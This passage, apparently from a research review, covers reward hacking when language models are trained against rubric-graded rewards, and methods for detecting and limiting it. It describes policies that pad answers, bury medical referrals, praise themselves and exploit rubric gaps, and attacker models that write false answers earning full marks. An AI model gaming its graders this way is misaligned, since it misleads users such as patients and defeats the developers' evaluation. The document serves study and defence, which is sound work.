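One objection to Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison is that judges without a rubric have biases of their own. The best-known bias is a preference for long answers, which can't explain the result because the panel preferred the shorter ones. But the instructions may have biased the panel toward short answers. The judges had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate.

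The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring their share. One or two false claims meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3. If one claim in ten were false, an answer with ten claims would get a 5 and an answer with thirty would get a 3. So the fall of 0.85 doesn't mean that the policy became less accurate per claim. Counting errors is still defensible, because a patient who acts on the longer answer faces more false advice.

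Judges without a rubric can also disagree with each other completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes policies trained on rubrics in four fields, with three training runs in each. Two judges without a rubric compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the original model's answer, excluding pairs where that judge had no clear preference.

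| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna, judging the same answers, preferred the original model's. DeepSeek did detect the padding. When asked separately whether each answer avoided repetition and unhelpful material, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. People could reasonably disagree about this too. In medicine, though, both judges preferred the original model, in line with Mahmoud and colleagues' result.

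### A check with physicians' criteria

Human-written criteria that the policy never trained on are a more reliable test than a judge's general preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two sets of HealthBench criteria to test a medical policy built on Qwen3-4B. One set was specific to each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The other was the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover things such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, the policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria.

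For example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these verdicts, and it agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with each other. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a much smaller fall of 8.2 points on the consensus criteria, instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna graded both models more harshly but also found a large fall, from 33.7 to 14.4. It is therefore more certain that scores fell than by how much.

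Before training, the researchers measured the incentive to exploit gaps in the rubric. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the training reward changed on a 100-point scale. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points on average, and naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised it by 7.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a simple paraphrase. Some of these changes may reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the rubric's gaps.

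The paper attributes this exploitation more to the weakness of weighted sums described earlier than to the criteria themselves, but its experiments support both explanations. All scores below are on the physicians' consensus criteria.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| The same sum, with one added criterion | 34.2 |
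| One overall score for the same criteria | 36.7 |
| One overall score, with the added criterion | 44.1 |

The added criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It recovered about 8 points, and replacing the sum with one overall score recovered about 11. The two changes together recovered 18 of the 28 points lost. This is a favourable test of the added criterion, which is close to what the physicians' criteria check, but it still shows that filling a gap in the rubric can change what the policy learns. Shortening the answers barely helped, so restoring a word limit might not be enough when a policy has learned to cover everything except the most important point.

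The damage also depends on the field. On a different set of general criteria, policies trained on summed verdicts lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Questions that the evidence can't answer

A rubric can also reward a false answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer has to say so. Each task comes with a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and which claims the documents rule out.

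The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate.

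In one task, the user demands a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A rubric written by a Sonnet model awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The designed answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, but the rubric wrongly treated the absence of trials as proof that the drug has no effect.

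Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks, and on 45 hard ones chosen because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed them. These are some of the exploitation rates, in percent:

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
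| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |

On the hard tasks, one crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging had an exploitation rate of 64%. Seven of the eleven models did worse. An attacker may learn from a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", exactly which unsupported claim to make. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited, but this result was likely because the same certificates were also used to define violations.

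When the rubric writer was told to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance also affects whether a rubric can be exploited. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that the attacker could exploit and some that it couldn't.

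The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model is used in the fourth step. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of the hard tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6-sol in 76%.

The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training can't do. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a small test without an attacker. A Sonnet model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one that scored highest on a rubric written by Opus. In the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the judge always picked an honest one. So a rubric that fails against a deliberate attack can still be useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between the two tests, since the policy can't read the rubric but can adapt to its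 rewards over thousands of answers.

### Finding the gaps before training

A developer can use the same kind of attack to improve a rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, start with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone, then repeat a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the answer's main defect.
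2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric so that it catches the defect.
5. The judge regrades the answer, which must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer model checks that the repair has kept the other valid criteria.

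The cycle runs at most seven times and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

In one example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the location. The new criterion still wouldn't catch a false claim about the city's population, even though the repair model is instructed to catch similar failures as well as the one it has seen.

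The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 70.1 |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no answer | 71.7 |
| Attacker writes an answer without a deliberate defect | 72.8 |
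| Best competing method | 74.0 |
| Full method | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. Most of the gain came from combining a concrete answer with a deliberate, confirmed defect. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the repairs mostly changed existing criteria. Stronger rubric writers sometimes gained less. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

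The repaired rubrics also produced better policies in most tests. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users and compared rubrics from five methods. *RubricArmor* had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. Some margins were small. On AlpacaEval with the length correction, Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.6 before training, 22.8 with the best competing method and 24.3 with the repaired rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0, 42.2 and 42.4.

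These results are only indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics are harder to exploit. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the final tests, so the two judges may share weaknesses. The same model also served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If it doesn't classify burying the notice period as harmful to a tenant, it won't attack the lease rubric on that point. Even if it did, it would probably reject the defect when acting as the quality judge.

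## Detecting and limiting exploitation

The training judge's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, so a developer can't use it to tell when exploitation starts. The developer needs a second measurement that training doesn't optimize.

### A monitoring routine

The experiments described so far suggest the following routine:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts that the policy will never train on.
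2. Every 20 to 25 steps, save a checkpoint and have it answer these prompts.
3. Grade the answers with the training judge and with a judge from another model family, using the same rubrics.
4. Have the outside judge compare some of the answers with the original model's, without the rubric.
5. Record the average length of the answers, the number of factual claims in them and the number that are false.
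6. Read some high-scoring answers from early and late checkpoints.
7. Stop when the training judge's score keeps rising but the outside judge's doesn't, and return to the checkpoint that the outside judge scored highest.

The outside judge adds fairly little to the cost of judging because it grades few answers. Grading 300 answers every 25 steps averages 12 per step, while the training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs graded roughly 2,000 per step. Even if the outside judge cost 20 times as much per answer, it would add about 12% to the total.

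A single drop in the outside judge's score may be due to chance. In the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score slipped from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.291 at step 250, and the decline only became clear at step 300. Waiting for two or three low scores in a row uses some extra computing time but loses nothing else, because the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints.

Step 4 is necessary because an outside judge with the same rubric misses whatever the rubric leaves out. When GPT-5.4, given no rubric, compared Mahmoud and colleagues' trained models with the original ones, the trained models kept winning on completeness. But in all four runs, they eventually lost more than half of the comparisons on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety.

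Answer length is the easiest warning sign to measure, though it doesn't prove exploitation. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a warning sign that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

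At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, let $\ell^{\text{with}}_{ij}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}_{ij}$ be the average log-probability per token in the two cases. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the gap is the average difference:

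$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{without}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{with}}_{ij}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because an answer written with the rubric is more probable with the rubric than without it. Suppose that at one point in a lease summary, the policy gives the word "notice" a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.1 without it. The gap for that word is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −1.61. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.4, the gap shrinks to −0.22. A gap close to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

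This is a useful target because the panel scores the policy's answers far higher when the policy can see the rubric. The original model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Even after training, neither weak-judge policy scored as well without the rubric as its original model had with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures improve early in training, which would produce a high correlation by itself. The timing is stronger evidence, because in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap then stalled or widened again while the training judge's score kept rising.

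The measure also worked for larger policies trained with the weak judge. For the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap was smallest at the checkpoint the panel scored highest. For the policy with 32 billion, it was smallest 75 steps before that checkpoint. Stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

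In both weak-judge runs, the panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so a decline in those answers doesn't explain why the gap shrank. Longer answers don't explain it either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

However, the gap is a single number for each checkpoint, so it can't show which criteria or answers earned undeserved credit. A developer still needs outside judges to calculate the exploitation rate. The gap also can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until near the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

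### An agent that reads the training logs

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced CHERRL, tests whether a language model can tell when exploitation began by reading what the policy wrote. The researchers gave an agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores from six runs in which the policy had exploited an added bonus, but withheld the ordinary judge's score and the bonus.

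The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, and counts how often the shortcut appears at checkpoints in between. It then searches more closely around the point where the shortcut starts to spread. The table compares the onset the agent estimated using Qwen3.5-plus with the onset the researchers had calculated. The range shows how far the calculated onset moves under different thresholds.

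| Run | Onset (step) | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Four of the specialised agent's six estimates fell within the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Its total error was 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Qwen model, and 274 for Claude Code using Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. The specialised agent cost about 5 cents per run, and Claude Code with Opus cost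 about $1.56.

The agent was less reliable at diagnosing the exploitation than at identifying when it began. In the run that rewarded friendly closings, for example, it attributed the exploitation to responses padded with remarks about the answer itself. A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the rubric.

People can follow the same search procedure by hand, but they need to look at the middle of the run. An early version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with particular words. It put the onset of the shortcut at step 631, where the shortcut was already obvious, instead of step 116, where it began.

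All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had one artificial bias that left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs rewarded errors that leave no such trace, like an answer that mentions the deposit but omits the conditions for keeping it.

### A stronger judge

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge produced the largest reduction in false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. But the stronger judge costs substantially more to run, and the policy still exploited gaps in the rubric.

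However, a more expensive or well-regarded model isn't necessarily a better training judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 0.322. In a further run with GPT-4o, it scored 0.335, but the judge calls cost $18.42, compared with about $1 for GPT-4o-mini.

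GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which probably favoured the policy trained on its grades. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the same answers, that policy's score fell from 0.339 to 0.308. The score of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 0.338 to 0.332, which made it the highest among the policies trained with a single judge.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the benefit of a stronger judge to appear. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the strong judge's advantage on HealthBench was also small at step 100 and grew later.

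### Dropping criteria at random

A trick that exploits a fixed rubric earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues leave a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, with a new selection at every step. All answers to the same prompt are graded with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and tests use the full rubric.

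If the program drops the repairs and length criteria from the lease rubric in one step, a closing sentence that fools the judge about repairs earns no reward in that step. But if it drops the criteria for false claims and length, summary B ties with D for first place even though B contains an invented obligation. A developer might therefore want to keep the most important criteria in every step, which the researchers suggest but did not test.

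It isn't obvious why this should help, because the trick still pays on average. Over many random selections, each answer's lead over its group shrinks by the same proportion, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that change. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from added noise. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, the variance of an answer's lead, before that division, is

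$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. A 6-point lead from one criterion adds 36 to the sum, while the same lead from six criteria worth 1 point each adds only 6. An advantage that depends on one trick is therefore noisier, which may slow the policy's learning of it. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

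The table shows the average scores, in percent, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the policies late in training (steps 400 to 600). The medical test is HealthBench-Hard and the science test is ResearchQA.

| Policy and test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
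| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical figure is doubtful, because a second run of the same set-up scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. In a wider test with Qwen3-8B on the medical prompts, dropping any share from 20% to 50% raised the score at least slightly, but dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5 points.

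Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science, Qwen3-8B fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more, since the best score without dropout was 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout and early stopping can also work together, since the best score with dropout was 69.8.

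Dropout needs only a small change to the reward program and no extra judge calls. It may work best with long rubrics, as the training rubrics averaged almost 30 criteria. Long rubrics often state one requirement several times, so a duplicate can keep rewarding a trick after the program drops the original. If three criteria duplicate each other, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

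They also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. The late medical score fell to 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. They had changed some details of the method and ran it only once.

### Combining judges

Two judges from different model families make partly different mistakes, so a second judge can expose some of the first one's errors. But Liu and colleagues found that training on the plain average of two judges' ratings did worse than training with the better judge alone. The policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307 on HealthBench, while the policies trained with only one of those judges scored 0.296 and 0.338.

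Their method, RaRE, weights each judge by its confidence and ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. Each judge assigns probabilities to the ratings from 1 to 5. From these, a program calculates judge $j$'s expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$ of the distribution. The reward is a weighted average, scaled to a maximum of 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

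Suppose one judge is certain that a lease summary deserves a 4, while the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a confidence of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The confidence-weighted rating is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the group's remaining answers. That answer's advantage is then zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

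| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring contested answers | 0.364 |

The improvement thus came from ignoring contested answers. The full method still scored higher when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, where answers can be checked without a judge, it scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant.

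The results are suspiciously sensitive to the disagreement threshold. On the half of the HealthBench prompts used to choose the threshold, lowering it from 30% to 25% reduced the score from 0.365 to 0.235, below the untrained model's 0.257 on the whole set. With Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330 on a smaller set of prompts, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't account for them.

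Ignoring an answer can also discard a low rating that was correct. In a later run, the rubric for an ethics question required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. RaRE ignored the answer, so the policy was neither rewarded nor penalized for it. Across four such runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to more than 99% of the ignored answers.

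Judge calls for a full run with RaRE cost $4.46, about a quarter of the cost with GPT-4o alone. Getting a reward took about twice as long as with one judge, although calling the two judges at the same time would reduce the delay.

### Added penalties

A developer who knows which tricks the policy is likely to use can penalise them directly. He et al. added a fixed set of criteria against known tricks to every rubric. This only works if someone has thought of the trick beforehand and the judge recognises it.

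A program can apply a length penalty, so the policy can't avoid it by persuading the grader. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer length fell from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314 on a sample of 1,000 prompts. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the test, which cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. The cutoff affected about 43% of answers from the policy trained without the penalty and almost none from the policy trained with it.

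A length penalty is easy to add, but it gives the policy no signal about what to leave out, which may be why shorter answers barely helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Updating the rubric during training

Some tricks and omissions become apparent only once the policy produces them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight of the current policy's answers with eight from a control model, one pair at a time. The control can be the original model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before the next update.

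In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same score as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that separates them. The researchers also wanted to catch self-praise, such as an answer that introduces its own advice as "the most relevant".

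They give a mathematical reason for filling such gaps. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which a perfect reward would push the policy's weights, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction in which the rubric pushes them. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $C$ depends on the policy and the sum covers the weights of all the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the greatest possible error. But this assumes that the new criterion belongs in the rubric and that the judge applies every criterion correctly, so the argument doesn't cover judge errors.

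The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Updating the rubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written ones. Their tests included two chatbot benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, and new prompts for which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses using human-written rubrics.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. For most prompts, GPT-4.1 first uses search results to write a permanent set of criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest reports and adds positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for bad behaviour. For example, a negative criterion can penalise copying passages word for word from sources, which can make the agent's citations look more accurate.

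To limit the amount of grading, the program discards added criteria on which every report gets the same score and keeps a fixed number of those on which scores vary most. This concentrates training on the criteria that currently distinguish the reports. Yang and colleagues' result with POW3R suggests a risk, since the criteria with the most varied scores may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

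The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 65.6 after it. This gain comes from the reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. The final run took 27,000 processor-hours.

Both methods add calls to a rubric-writing model throughout training and give the judge more criteria to check. They also make the training score harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 at step 300 may be based on a different rubric from a score of 0.8 at step 100. Scoring against a fixed set of test rubrics avoids this problem.

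### Judge errors, rubric gaps and independent tests

Judge errors and rubric gaps need different measures. A better judge or a second one can catch false credit, but neither can penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. New criteria can cover such a fault, but the judge may misapply them.

| Measure | Mainly addresses | Tests other than model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Judge errors | GPQA-Diamond, in the five-judge comparison |
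| Dropping criteria | Judge errors | None |
| RaRE | Judge errors | GPQA-Diamond, no significant gain |
| Length penalty | Both, but only where they reward length | None |
| Criteria from compared answers | Rubric gaps and visible tricks | GPQA-Diamond and school mathematics |
| *DR Tulu*'s changing rubrics | Rubric gaps and visible tricks | None among the four benchmarks above |

HealthBench doesn't count as an independent test in this table, because a model still decides whether each answer meets the physicians' criteria.
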